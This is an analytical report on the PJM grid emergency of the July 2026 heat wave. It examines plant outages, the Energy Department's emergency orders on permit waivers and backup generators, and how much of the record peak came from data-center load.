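One reason is that too many plants broke down. With average outages, PJM would have had about 5,600 MW more on July 2. Based on the table's evening column, that would have covered the reserve requirement with about 4,200 MW left over. PJM would then have needed about 1,900 MW of demand response instead of 6,113 MW. By this estimate, the breakdowns explain most of the emergency.

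The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026) disputes that PJM was dangerously short. It calculates that operating reserves were about 6,500 MW above the required level in the hottest hours and never less than 55 percent above it, which is consistent with PJM having no reserve shortage that evening. However, the 6,500 MW surplus is barely larger than the demand response in use at the time, and reserves counted across PJM could not all have reached Virginia. The association's argument is stronger if demand response is treated as one of the resources customers pay for, since it then did its job, but PJM had little left to call on after using it.

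The association blames high prices on PJM's slow approval of new plants and on "speculative" demand forecasts. Forecasts can raise what customers pay for capacity, but they can't have caused the shortage on July 2, which came from actual load and too little available generation. The complaint about slow approvals is more relevant, because operational capacity rose by only 1 GW from summer 2025 to summer 2026 while the 90/10 forecast rose by 2.5 GW. PJM's expected margin on a very hot day therefore fell by about 1.5 GW.

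A plant that closes and a new one still waiting for a connection both leave PJM with less capacity, so the total cannot show whether retirements or slow connections matter more. Some old plants were running only because of federal orders or contracts, and without them the July 2 balance would have been worse. Dajewski blamed the tight supply on new capacity not keeping up with demand. The July 14 capacity auction supports this view for later years. It fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's requirement for 2028/2029, according to Energy GPS. *Facing economic, capacity, and regulatory pressures, PJM offers new policies* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that PJM planned a special auction to fill the gap.

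New load also helps explain why PJM had less room for error in 2026 than a few years earlier. Energy GPS compares evening load with the temperature in Philadelphia and finds that load on equally hot days has risen from year to year. One city is a rough guide to the weather across PJM, but this is better evidence of new load than the rise in the peaks alone, which comes partly from hotter days. Extra heat and additional plant failures made July 2 so much harder than July 1. New customers could not have added thousands of megawatts of load overnight.

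## What did the Energy Department's orders allow, and did data centers switch to backup generators?

PJM never ordered data centers onto their backup generators during the July 2026 heat wave. On June 30 the US Department of Energy authorized it to do so as a last resort. PJM warned utilities on July 2 and 3 that it might, but withdrew the warning each evening. The department issued another order on June 30 that let power plants exceed the limits in their environmental permits, and PJM used it.

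| | Order 202-26-32 | Order 202-26-33 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Power plants | Customers' backup generators |
| PJM's request | June 29 | June 27 |
| What PJM could do | Run plants beyond their permit limits | Direct large customers to use their own generators, as a last resort |
| Extended through | July 6 | July 7 |
| Used in the heat wave | Yes, at 17 plants | No |

Some data centers may have run their generators on July 2 and 3 anyway, because PJM has contracts with certain customers and pays them to do that in an emergency. Those contracts are separate from the federal order.

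### What section 202(c) allows

The department issued both orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* traces this emergency authority to 1935 and describes it as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the US electricity system operates. Judging by the order numbers, the department appears to have issued 33 such orders in the first half of 2026.

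The Secretary of Energy decides whether an emergency exists. The legal grounds include a sudden increase in demand and a shortage of electricity, power plants or transmission lines, as well as a catch-all for "other causes". Usually a grid operator or utility applies, but the Secretary can also act without a request. Applying takes little effort. In January 2026, Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that they could notify the department "even merely by phone call", the American Public Power Association reported.

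An order that conflicts with an environmental rule expires within 90 days unless the department renews it. PJM cited this limit when it asked for an order starting May 22, 2026, for Wagner Unit 4, an oil-burning plant near Baltimore. The department must also restrict such an order to the hours needed to meet the emergency and keep it consistent with environmental law as far as practicable.

A company that breaks an environmental rule because it is obeying an Energy Department order is not considered to have violated the law. Congress added this protection in 2015. Before then, a plant owner could have to choose between defying the Energy Secretary and breaking pollution rules.

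### The waiver for power plants

Some environmental permits cap the pollution a power plant unit may emit in an hour, and others cap the hours it may run or the fuel it may burn over 12 months. A unit that normally runs only a few days a year can use up its allowance in a long heat wave. In his June 29 request, Bryson listed limits on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, ammonia and wastewater.

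The limits varied among the plants on the list that PJM (2026) sent the department on July 1. A 145 MW plant at Hazleton, Pennsylvania, had an hourly limit on nitrogen oxides. Two 11 MW sets of diesel engines in western Pennsylvania had a cap on their running hours over 12 months. At the 825 MW Delta 5-7 plant, carbon monoxide limits held down output at the peak.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-32* (2026) directed PJM to run such units only as needed for reliability. PJM could add a unit by written notice, without a new order, though the department could then reject it. The waiver also covered the hours the unit had run before the notice. Bryson's request refers to a single unit, but by July 9 the list covered 594 units at 51 plants, with a combined capacity of about 20.4 GW, or 11 percent of PJM's total.

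The department's public record of the order, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), shows that PJM was still updating the list at 5:15 p.m. on July 2, 40 minutes before load peaked. Dajewski names "notification to PJM" of emission limits as one of the week's challenges, so PJM probably learned of some limits late.

Most of the listed units never needed the waiver. Owners reported that 94 units at 17 plants, with a combined capacity of about 3.25 GW, ran above their limits for 1,107 hours in total, or just under 12 hours per unit. If the units were all the same size and ran at full output, they would have produced about 38,000 megawatt-hours in those hours, less than a quarter of what PJM's customers used in the peak hour of July 2.

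The 3.25 GW figure includes every unit that exceeded a limit at any time during the heat wave, not necessarily at the same time. A unit with an hourly pollution limit could also have kept running at lower output without the waiver, so PJM would not necessarily have been 3.25 GW shorter at the peak. But PJM had so little spare capacity on the evening of July 2 that losing even a third of the 3.25 GW would have mattered.

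#### Hours that do not count

Emissions, running hours and fuel use under the order do not count toward limits that apply over 30 days or 12 months.

Suppose a unit is limited to 500 hours in any 12 months and has already run 480. If it runs another 60 hours in a heat wave, its total is 540. An ordinary waiver would excuse the extra 40 hours, but the unit would then have to stay off until enough of its earlier hours were more than a year old. Under the department's rule, the 60 hours don't count toward the limit, so the total stays at 480 and the unit can run 20 more hours that summer.

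The rule keeps plants available for the next heat wave. It also means the extra pollution comes on top of the yearly allowance, and the owner does not have to make up for it later. The department based the rule on a February 4, 2026, decision about its orders during Winter Storm Fern in January.

#### An example from July 6

PJM had to report each day which units had relied on the waiver. PJM's *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) for July 6 lists Wagner 4 and Cordova 3, a unit in the Chicago zone that ran for 24 hours. Power Magazine reported in 2025 that Wagner 4 has a capacity of 397 MW and may burn oil for only 438 hours a year.

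The worst was over by July 6. PJM's operations log shows no hot weather or energy emergency alert for that day, although the extended waiver was still in force. Wagner 4 may have run because of an overloaded line, since PJM was limiting power sales that evening to protect a 500-kilovolt line north of Baltimore. That is unlikely to be why Cordova, in Illinois, ran around the clock. PJM gave no reason in the report, so it is hard to tell whether Cordova's 24 hours met the condition that units run only as needed.

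### The order on backup generators

Data centers keep backup generators, mostly diesel, in case the grid fails. If a data center drawing 100 MW switches to them, load on the grid falls by 100 MW and the computers keep running. This relieves PJM's grid as much as cutting power to homes using 100 MW, without causing a blackout.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33* (2026) authorized PJM to direct data centers and other large sites to run their backup generators before or during an EEA 3, the alert level for cutting off customers. The order also covered backup batteries. Sites would have had to comply once PJM gave the direction. The order exempted sites whose generators serve a critical need, such as hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants and gas pipelines. Within a day, PJM would have had to send the department a list of every generator it called on.

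Wright justified the order partly by an "abrupt, unexpected increase in demand" relative to earlier forecasts. That was an exaggeration, because the forecast he cited for July 2 was 162,860 MW, more than 6,000 MW below the load PJM had included in its own plans for a very hot summer. He had better evidence for the generation shortage he also cited, since Bryson had written on June 27 that PJM might not meet its reserve requirement for the following days.

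#### From PJM to the data center

PJM does not direct data centers itself. The chain runs from PJM to the utilities that own transmission lines, from them to the local distribution companies and power suppliers, and from those to the customer. Attachment O of PJM's emergency manual sets out the steps, which an early June draft by PJM describes as follows:

1. Utilities report how many megawatts of large load could move to backup generation within 15 minutes.
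2. PJM issues a warning and tells the affected utilities how many megawatts it expects to need.
3. PJM issues an "action", the actual order, in a conference call to those utilities. Customers then have 15 minutes to switch.
4. When conditions improve, PJM tells the utilities when their customers may return to grid power.

In a general shortage of generation, PJM would first call on large loads in the zones that are short, then on those in zones with a surplus. If the problem is an overloaded line, it would choose sites by their effect on that line. For example, a 100 MW data center close to the line might relieve it by 50 MW, and one farther away by only 5 MW.

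PJM's members approved the procedure on June 24, three days before Bryson asked for the federal order. The manual makes the switch to backup generators a last resort but still places it before a voltage reduction, because PJM counts the relief from a voltage reduction as part of its reserves and wants to keep it for a sudden failure.

The rules left open which customers they covered. The order sets no threshold, and the manual's draft uses "data centers" and "large loads" interchangeably until NERC approves a definition. Bryson defined a large load as a site with a peak of at least 50 MW at its connection to the grid, which can include a factory.

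It was also unclear who would operate the switch. Some wording in the marked-up draft has utilities disconnect the customer, remotely or by sending staff, while other wording has them help the customer switch. Bryson asked the department to make clear that disconnection was lawful. The order's numbered instructions direct generators to run but do not mention disconnecting anyone. If an owner had refused or delayed, the utility's authority to disconnect the site could have been disputed.

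### How close did PJM come to using it?

PJM's log contains no backup-generator action for July 2 or 3. Hanson also writes that the step "was not exercised".

Reports that data centers were "ordered onto" backup power that week are therefore wrong. The order is easy to misread because it "requires the operation" of backup generators, but that requirement applied only if PJM called on them. DiGangi correctly reported on July 2 that PJM had approval to curtail data centers as a last resort.

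PJM's chief operating officer, Bresler (2026), described the evening in the July 3 *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33*. Bresler wrote that PJM had been "close to" triggering the action "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen", meaning that PJM would have needed the generators if something else had failed.

The department left out that condition when it granted the extension the same day. Its *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) describes conditions on July 2 as having "nearly compelled" PJM to use the generators. The same paragraph gives the forecast for July 4 as about 140,000 MW, while Bresler had written 148,725 MW, so it is a loose summary of his letter, and the letter is better evidence.

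The June 30 finding based the emergency on a shortage of generation facilities, and the extension also cited a shortage of transmission facilities. The broader grounds fit the events of July 2 better, because PJM issued the warning under its procedure for overloaded lines.

### Data centers in paid demand response

Customers in PJM's emergency demand response class make the same switch to backup generators, but they do it under contract and are paid for it. PJM called on all of them on both July 2 and July 3.

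Baker classifies these customers by permit and notice time, not by business, so it is unclear how many were data centers. Any data centers among them cannot have accounted for much load, because the whole emergency class was roughly 200 MW, about the size of one or two very large data centers.

Data centers can also take part in the larger pre-emergency class, for instance by postponing computing work or using generators with less restrictive permits. Some may therefore have run their generators during the heat wave.

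### The earlier orders of 2026

The policy began with Energy Secretary Wright, who complained in December 2025 that 35 GW of backup generators were "just sitting there", according to E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, he wrote to grid operators about using them, according to the Department of Energy's *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (2026).

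The first order followed two days later and went to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, according to the Department of Energy. It had the same last-resort condition as PJM's later order. On January 26 the department gave PJM its first such authorization, valid through January 31, and Duke Energy received one for the Carolinas. PJM's second authorization ran from May 18 to 20, during that month's hot spell.

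The first reported use of an Energy Department authorization to run backup generators was in Florida. The American Public Power Association says the generators ran there in February 2026, when the department issued three emergency orders during unusually cold weather.

### Objections to the backup-generator order

#### Pollution

Before the heat wave, the Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* objected that the order would increase air pollution that harms health. Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, and the nitrogen oxides help form ground-level ozone on hot, sunny days. The exhaust would also be concentrated, because Northern Virginia, in Dominion's zone, has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and under its rules PJM would call on the sites nearest an overloaded line.

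Bryson had asked for permission to use the generators regardless of federal, state or local environmental limits. The department still required monitoring and record keeping as far as feasible, and limited operation to the times PJM specified. Wright has shown little patience with environmental objections. "Emissions rules or whatever … people, come on," he said of the idle generators, according to E&E News.

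I think the case for running the generators for an hour or two on a day like July 2 is stronger than the case against it. The alternative would have been to cut off air conditioning in homes at around 100°F, which can kill people. If the blackout had reached data centers, their diesel generators would have started anyway. The objection becomes stronger if such orders become routine, and the June 30 order was already PJM's third in just over five months.

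PJM did not use the order on data centers' backup generators in July, so it caused no pollution. The less novel waiver for power plants caused pollution for 1,107 hours.

#### Who would pay?

The order directs the affected parties to file any rate changes with FERC and states that they can recover costs under section 202(c). A data center could presumably seek compensation for fuel and wear, but the department did not decide which customers would pay. The order also states that the backup generators are not a capacity resource, so their owners could not expect the yearly payment that demand response customers receive for being available.

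Data-center owners have other reasons to object. They bought the generators for outages, and a site already running on them has no second source if one fails. It also burns fuel it may need if the grid goes down later that night. Owners who want to be paid can join demand response, but PJM would then call on them earlier and more often. Some may prefer to stay out and accept the small risk of a federal order.

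#### How much load could move?

The department's figure of more than 35 GW of unused backup generation covers the whole country, and PJM has not published a figure for its own territory. When a utility proposed adding a table to the manual listing the megawatts available from each transmission owner, PJM declined because it expected the values to change with each event.

Even a regional total would overstate the relief, because it would include generators at exempt sites, sites below Bryson's 50 MW threshold, and sites that cannot switch within 15 minutes. Data centers also tend to install spare generators in case one fails. A site that draws 60 MW when busy and has 90 MW of generators can take only 60 MW off the grid, and less when it is not busy.

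## How much of the peak came from data centers?

Data centers probably drew about 11,000 MW at the peak of July 2, 2026. That is 6.5 percent of the 168,158 MW that PJM estimates customers would have used without demand response. No measurement for that hour could be found from PJM, its market monitor or Dominion, so the 11,000 MW figure is estimated from totals for other dates and from forecasts. PJM's estimate exceeds the 2006 record of 165,563 MW by about 2,600 MW, which is roughly how much data-center demand had grown since the summer of 2025. Without data centers, the same heat would have produced a peak of about 157,000 MW, below the 2006 record.

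### The available figures

The 11,000 MW figure comes from Souder, who wrote in mid-October that PJM had about that much data-center load "already on the system". He did not say whether it was a peak or an average, or whether it applied to October or the summer.

PJM gets its data on existing data centers from the utilities, which submit them in September with their requests to adjust the next load forecast. In its accuracy report, PJM (2026) compares the data for July 2025 with its forecast for that month:

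| Zone | Forecast for July 2025 (MW) | Actual, July 2025 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 |
| American Electric Power (Indiana to Virginia) | 1,761 | 1,726 |
| ComEd (Chicago) | 546 | 623 |
| PSEG (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 |
| Ten other zones | 169 | – |
| Total | 7,735 | 8,167 |

The higher total in PJM's original chart, 8,167 MW, is the historical figure, though it is easy to mistake for the forecast. A separate bar chart for 2025, which *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026) identifies as historical data from the utilities, puts Dominion's zone at 68.1 percent of the total. Only the 8,167 MW total matches that share, with 5,563 MW in Dominion's zone.

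Two suppliers' figures also fit. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion Energy's data-center practice, put the company's data-center load at 4 GW at the 2025 peak. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, which serves part of the same zone, reported 1,387 MW for July 2025 (NOVEC, 2025). Together these come to about 5.4 GW, and smaller cooperatives and rounding can account for the rest.

The 8,167 MW total is incomplete because nine of the 14 zones supplied no historical data and PJM withheld Baltimore's, which would have revealed a single customer's use. The gap looks small, since PJM had forecast only 169 MW for those ten zones in 2025 and they make up less than 5 percent of its forecast for 2026. But these forecasts count only the load that utilities asked PJM to treat separately. An older data center near Philadelphia could be part of PJM's ordinary commercial load and appear in neither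 column.

In the four zones with data, actual load was 8 percent higher than forecast. For the short term, this is some evidence against the frequent criticism that PJM exaggerates data-center demand. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of the 2030 forecasts, which depend on projects that developers have not yet built.

Only forecasts of data-center load are available for July 2026. PJM's January 2025 forecast, used in the capacity auction for the year that began on June 1, 2026, included 11,993 MW of data-center load, according to Monitoring Analytics. A year later, PJM cut its forecast of total summer load by 2,564 MW, partly because it had adopted stricter rules for counting data centers. Under those rules, described in *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026), only projects with firm commitments count toward capacity purchases. PJM also assumes that a data center takes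 at least three years to reach full demand and then uses 70 percent of its contracted capacity, unless the utility can justify a higher share.

If data centers accounted for the whole cut, the newer forecast would include about 9,400 MW of data-center load. Souder's figure of 11,000 MW falls between that and 12,000 MW. This range is 5.6 to 7.1 percent of the July 2 estimate.

NOVEC's data show that contracts are a poor predictor of load. Its 67 data centers had contracted for 3,034 megavolt-amperes (roughly equivalent to megawatts) by July 2025 but drew less than half of that at the peak. NOVEC expected 28 more data centers and a load of 2,053 MW by July 2026, an increase of 666 MW in one year and twice as much as in any of the previous four years.

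Better figures may be available soon. The meeting list on PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page shows that Dominion, NOVEC, American Electric Power and other companies submitted new documents in September 2026, which may include their load for July. PJM plans to publish an accuracy report every May, so its own total for July 2026 could appear in May 2027.

### Did a year of growth decide the record?

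Data-center load rose by about 2,800 MW between July 2025 and October 2026, if the two totals are comparable. PJM's estimate for July 2 exceeds the metered 2006 record of 165,563 MW by 2,595 MW. If data centers had stopped growing in July 2025, the estimate would have been just below the record.

This result is fragile because the October figure probably includes growth that came after July 2. If the increase was spread evenly over the 15 months, it would have reached about 2,270 MW by the day of the peak, which is less than the margin. The auction forecast gives a larger increase. The table shows what remains of the 168,158 MW after subtracting each growth estimate, alongside both versions of the 2006 peak.

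| Data-center load assumed for July 2, 2026 | Growth since July 2025 (MW) | Peak without the growth (MW) | Against 165,563 MW (metered) | Against 166,929 MW (unrestricted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,993 MW (auction forecast) | 3,826 | 164,332 | 1,231 below | 2,597 below |
| 11,000 MW (October figure) | 2,833 | 165,325 | 238 below | 1,604 below |
| 10,433 MW (October figure, scaled back to July) | 2,266 | 165,892 | 329 above | 1,037 below |

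In every row of the last column, which compares like with like, data-center growth is larger than the 1,229 MW by which PJM's estimate of unrestricted load on July 2 exceeded the previous record. NOVEC's expected increase alone would supply more than half of that margin. So if unrestricted load did set a record, it probably would not have done so without the past year's data centers. But if PJM's estimate is too high by 1,229 MW or more, unrestricted load did not set a record.

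Some of the apparent growth may come from how the totals were calculated. If Souder's 11,000 MW includes zones missing from the 2025 total, the growth since 2025 is overstated by the amount those zones already used. The growth could also be understated, because the 2025 total adds each zone's highest load in July, and that sum is too high if the zones peaked at different hours. Both errors are probably in the low hundreds of megawatts.

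During the week of the heat wave, each extra degree in the region's average high temperature added between 2.4 and a little over 3 GW to the peak. If July 2 had been one degree cooler, load would have been lower by about as much as if no new data centers had been added for a year.

### A peak with no data centers at all

Subtracting 11,000 MW from PJM's estimate leaves about 157,200 MW, which is 9,800 MW below the unrestricted peak of 2006. The 2006 figure still includes data centers, so this comparison overstates the drop in the rest of the region's load, but not by enough to erase it. For the rest of the load to be as high in 2026 as in 2006, data centers would have had to use at least 9,800 MW in 2006, more than PJM counted in July 2025 after years of rapid growth.

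The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without the data centers. Some of the computing might have gone to smaller server rooms in offices, and cheaper electricity might have kept a few factories open. Neither effect seems likely to come close to 9,800 MW.

If the data centers had been switched off overnight before July 2 and every power plant kept, the emergency measures for the region would have been unnecessary. The remaining demand of 157,200 MW is about 5,000 MW less than the load PJM actually served that afternoon, so PJM could have met it without demand response. But if nobody had built the data centers, PJM would have bought less capacity and plant owners would probably have closed more of their old units, so the margin on a very hot day might have been little better.

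PJM makes a similar separation in its forecasts, though it has not published one for July 2. In the zones that have data, it first subtracts data-center load from the commercial electricity use reported to the federal government and from its own hourly history. It then fits its forecasting model to the remaining load, projects that forward, and adds the whole expected data-center load. Without the first step, the model would project past data-center growth into the future, and the forecast would count that growth twice.

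PJM also publishes a smaller number, the data-center load "above embedded". To get it, PJM reruns the model with the data centers left in the history and subtracts the result from its official forecast. Mooney (2026), in *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, gives an example in which data-center load grows from nothing in 2021 to 100 MW in 2025 and 150 MW in 2026. A straight line through the first five years would reach 115 MW in 2026, so only 35 MW of the 150 MW counts as above embedded.

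For the summer of 2026, the monitor lists 11,993 MW of data-center load, of which 7,892 MW is "above embedded," meaning beyond what the forecast already includes before the data-center adjustment. The 7,892 MW figure is useful for judging how much that adjustment changes a forecast. Subtracting it from the July 2 peak, however, would leave in more than 4,000 MW that data centers also use.

### Steady load and heat-driven load

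A data center runs its computers day and night, so it raises load at 4 a.m. about as much as at 6 p.m. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) puts the industry's load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, at about 90 percent. A group of data centers with a peak of 100 MW therefore uses about 90 MW on average. Their cooling systems use more power in hot weather, but with a load factor this high, that can raise their load only slightly above average.

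Across PJM as a whole, load averaged 94,068 MW from January 1 to July 6, 2026, according to the monitor, and the highest metered hour was more than 70 percent above that. Data centers made up about a tenth of the average load, compared with 6.5 percent of the peak. Their share is smallest on the hottest afternoons because air conditioners add tens of thousands of megawatts to total load.

From June 29 to July 2, PJM's daily peak rose by about 24 GW, counting the demand response. Heat caused nearly all of that increase, since data centers cannot have contributed much in three days. The data centers did raise the level from which the increase started.

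For this reason there is no single correct way to divide the peak between the heat and the data centers, and blaming only one means taking the other as given. The July 2 estimate was almost 11,800 MW above what PJM expected in normal weather, so without the unusual heat the peak would have been about 156,400 MW. Without the data centers it would have been about 157,200 MW. Each added 11,000 to 12,000 MW, and without both the peak would not have passed the 2006 record of 165,563 MW.

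The monitor's data for all hours also point to growth in steady load. In the seven months to July 2026, average load rose by 1,721 MW in on-peak hours (weekday daytime and evening) and by 2,281 MW in off-peak hours (nights and weekends), according to a presentation by the monitor (Utility Dive, 2026). More air conditioning would mostly have raised the on-peak figure, whereas more data centers raise both by about the same amount. New rooftop solar panels can hold down the daytime increase.

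Weather may also explain some of this pattern. A cold January raises load at night, when electric heating runs hardest, and January 2026 brought Winter Storm Fern. The pattern is consistent with data-center growth but doesn't prove it.

### July 2, 2026 against June 23, 2025

The highest unrestricted load of 2025 was 160,649 MW, on June 23. PJM's estimate for July 2, 2026 is 7,509 MW higher, much more than one year of data-center growth could add. A fair comparison has to adjust for the weather, as PJM's weather-normalized peak does. PJM has not yet published the normalized peak for 2026, so the table uses the January forecast for normal weather.

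| | June 23, 2025 (MW) | July 2, 2026 (MW) | Increase (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in normal weather | 153,870 | 156,373 (forecast) | 2,503 |
| Added by unusual weather | 6,779 | 11,785 | 5,006 |
| Unrestricted peak | 160,649 | 168,158 | 7,509 |

About a third of the increase came from underlying growth and two thirds from more extreme weather. That underlying growth is close to the estimated growth in data-center load over the same period, 2,300 to 2,800 MW, which suggests that other uses hardly grew. The two estimates are not fully independent, because PJM's forecast for 2026 already includes projected data-center growth.

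The second row is the third minus the first, so it includes any error in PJM's estimate. If customers cut 2,000 MW less on July 2 than the aggregators expected, the part added by weather falls from 11,785 to 9,785 MW and underlying growth makes up 45 percent of the increase. The calendar may also have contributed, since June 23, 2025 was a Monday, while July 2 was the fourth day of rising heat in a working week.

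Metered peaks give a misleading picture of this growth. Energy GPS puts them at 147.8 GW in 2022, 152.6 GW in 2024, 160.2 GW in 2025 and 162.2 GW in 2026. Weather caused much of the 7.6 GW jump from 2024 to 2025, and demand response kept most of the next year's increase out of the metered peak, which rose only 2 GW. From 2022 to 2026, metered peaks rose by 14.4 GW, which is more than all the data centers in PJM use today, so data centers could not have caused the entire rise even if none had existed in 2022.

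### Twenty years of efficiency offset the growth

PJM's forecast peak for 2026, which assumes normal weather, is only 1.5 percent above its weather-normalized peak for 2006.

Data center load grew over this period, so the rest of the load must have fallen. Subtracting the 8,167 MW that data centers used in July 2025 from that summer's normalized peak leaves about 145,700 MW for all other uses. That is about 8,350 MW less than the full normalized peak of 2006, which also included some data center load. If data centers used 1,000 MW in 2006, a purely illustrative figure, other load fell by about 7,350 MW, or 5 percent, even though the region's economy and number of households had grown.

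The part of the peak that does not depend on the weather, which includes data centers, fell by about 5,700 MW from 2006 to 2019. Data centers were adding load during those years, so load from other uses must have fallen by more than that. Efficiency probably explains most of the drop, and the decline of heavy industry after the recession may explain some of it.

Rooftop solar also lowered the peak, but each new panel lowers it less than the one before because solar shifts the peak toward sunset. In Mooney's forecast presentation, PJM's simulated summer peaks eventually fall mostly between 6 and 7 p.m.

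Data centers may account for most of the rise in the normalized peak since 2022. The peak rose by almost 5,000 MW from 2022 to 2025, while NOVEC's data-center load grew from 545 to 1,387 MW, or about two and a half times. If data centers across PJM had grown at the same rate, they would have added about 5,000 MW, enough to explain the whole rise. But NOVEC serves one of the fastest-growing parts of the market, so data centers across PJM probably added less than that, and other uses may have contributed a little.

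PJM expects its large-load adjustments, which are mostly data centers, to grow by 35.1 GW from 2026 to 2031, while total peak demand grows by 34.6 GW, according to Modo Energy. This implies that all other demand combined will shrink slightly.

### Why the effect is larger in Virginia

Data centers' share is 6.5 percent across PJM, but their load is concentrated in Dominion's zone. In July 2025, the zone had 5,563 MW of data-center load, equal to 23 percent of its January 2025 peak of 24,678 MW. PJM's forecast for 2026 puts 61.6 percent of data-center load in the zone. That share of the 11,000 MW is about 6,800 MW, or more than a quarter of the January 2025 peak. In the rest of PJM, data centers make up about 3 percent of load.

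Blackwell reported that seven of Dominion Energy's 54 data-center customers accounted for 72 percent of the group's total demand in 2025. He described Virginia's data-center market as larger than the next five US markets combined.

A data center's location matters because the lines into Virginia were full on July 2. A new 100 MW data center in Illinois can draw on any plant in the region with power to spare. When the lines are full, the same data center in Northern Virginia has to get its power from nearby plants. If those plants are already at full output, PJM must reduce someone else's load. The figures above imply growth of 1,200 MW in Dominion's zone since July 2025, which is more than the 710 MW of demand response that PJM used in May to relieve the lines around Washington, Baltimore and Virginia.

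Data centers explain only part of the trouble in these areas. The accuracy report shows almost no data center load around Baltimore and Washington. PJM had forecast 12 MW for Baltimore's zone in 2025, and its forecasts for Washington's zone include none before 2029. Yet PJM had to order every available plant in both zones to full output on July 2. Both zones depend on imports because they have too few plants of their own, and Virginia's data centers make this worse by drawing power over some of the same lines.

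An accident three weeks later showed how much load is concentrated in one area. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's zone caused about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup power, according to Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. It was the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. A fault briefly lowers the voltage, and Wharton thinks the likely cause of the transfer was the customers' "voltage ride-through", meaning how well their equipment tolerates such a dip before disconnecting from the grid.

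The event also provides the closest available public measurement of the zone's data-center load in July 2026. Data centers are the only customers in the area with that much backup power, so at least 3,800 MW of their load was probably running there early on a Wednesday morning. It is unclear how much stayed connected. If the 6,800 MW estimate is right, a little over half of the zone's data-center load switched to backup power at once.

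PJM expects data-center load to become less concentrated in Dominion's zone, which should have about 36 percent of the region's total by 2030, with more of the load near Chicago and in eastern Pennsylvania. Virginia's load would still grow. In June, Dominion had requests from large customers for about 70 GW (Dominion Energy, 2026), nearly three times the zone's highest peak so far, though many of these projects will never be built.

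### Disagreement over the cause

PJM's managers mainly blamed data centers and the slow arrival of new supply. Souder wrote that most of the new demand comes from data centers and other large customers, and that this demand is growing faster than generation and transmission. This fairly describes the trend, but it does not explain why July 2 was so much harder than July 1. Souder also blamed hot weather that now comes earlier and stays later.

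The market monitor wants PJM to take data centers out of the regular capacity market and buy capacity for them in a separate auction, so that other customers do not pay for it. It attributes 46 percent of capacity charges in the last four auctions to data centers. That is much higher than their 6.5 percent share of the July 2 peak because the auctions cover data centers that PJM expects as late as 2029, and because a little extra demand raises the price everyone pays when supply is short.

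Among market analysts, FactSet calls the heat wave a possible "catalyst" on top of a longer-term shift in demand and supply. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and FactSet notes that data centers account for about 30 GW of that. Energy GPS attributes much of the rise in load on equally hot days to data centers. The weather-normalized figures support both views, but the growth so far is much smaller than the forecast growth.

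Before the summer, some analysts thought worries about data centers were exaggerated. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* argued that talk of a crisis was doubtful because PJM's stricter rules had lowered the forecast for summer 2026 by nearly 2,500 MW. The July peak does not refute that argument, because a forecast for normal weather can be right even when a record heat wave pushes load far above it. But the lower forecast was little help on the peak day, when heat added almost 12,000 MW.

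The data-center industry does not seem to have commented publicly on its share of the July peak. It could reasonably argue that peaks are so high because of air conditioning, which PJM must supply at full strength only a few days a year. A data center with a load factor of 90 percent pays for plants and lines all year. This argument is weaker when capacity is short, because a steady customer still adds to the peak hour in proportion to its size, and PJM cannot count on a data center being idle then.

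Others emphasize supply. Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid's data center challenges*, compares PJM with Texas, which also has a data-center boom and broke its demand record in mid-July. Texas needed no emergency measures and saw no jump in prices. Storrow credits the state's large amount of solar power and batteries. The comparison shows that data centers and extreme heat need not cause an emergency if there is enough supply at the right time.

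Solar alone would not have solved PJM's problem, because the greatest need for other plants on July 2 came later in the evening, as solar output was fading. PJM's solar farms produced up to 14,348 MW in a single hour during the first half of 2026, up from 1,879 MW in 2020, according to the monitor. More batteries could have stored some of the afternoon's power for the evening, but with supply so tight that day, PJM would also have needed spare generation to charge them.

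## Has PJM come under the same strain since July 2?

PJM has not had a day as serious as July 2, when it called on all its demand response customers and declared EEA 2. But it has called on demand response since the July heat wave, during both September hot spells and on October 13 and 14, 2026. In October it needed demand response at a load of only about 112,000 MW, some 50,000 MW less than at the July peak. PJM also failed to buy all the capacity it wants for the year that begins in June 2028.

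### Heat and smoke, July 14 to 17

The heat returned within two weeks. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) puts the highest hourly load at 159,021 MW, between 5 and 6 p.m. on July 15. PJM declared a level 1 Energy Emergency Alert (EEA 1) but no higher level, and its list of emergency steps for those days includes no demand response.

Metered load on July 15 was only 2 percent lower than on July 2, but customers were already cutting their use on July 2. PJM estimates that unrestricted load on July 2 was about 9,100 MW above the July 15 peak. The average high across the region was 93°F on July 15, four degrees lower than on July 2.

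Smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada settled over the region from July 15 to 17 and kept temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the day-ahead forecast. The smoke made solar output harder to predict by dimming the sunlight, but it probably helped PJM on balance by reducing demand. At the rate load changed with temperature between June 30 and July 1, a two-degree drop would cut load by almost 5,000 MW.

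Outages reached 17,707 MW, nearly as high as at the July 2 peak and again far above the 12,800 MW in PJM's summer plan. Outages this high in two hot spells so close together suggest that the plan was too optimistic about how plants perform in extreme heat, rather than that PJM had one unlucky day.

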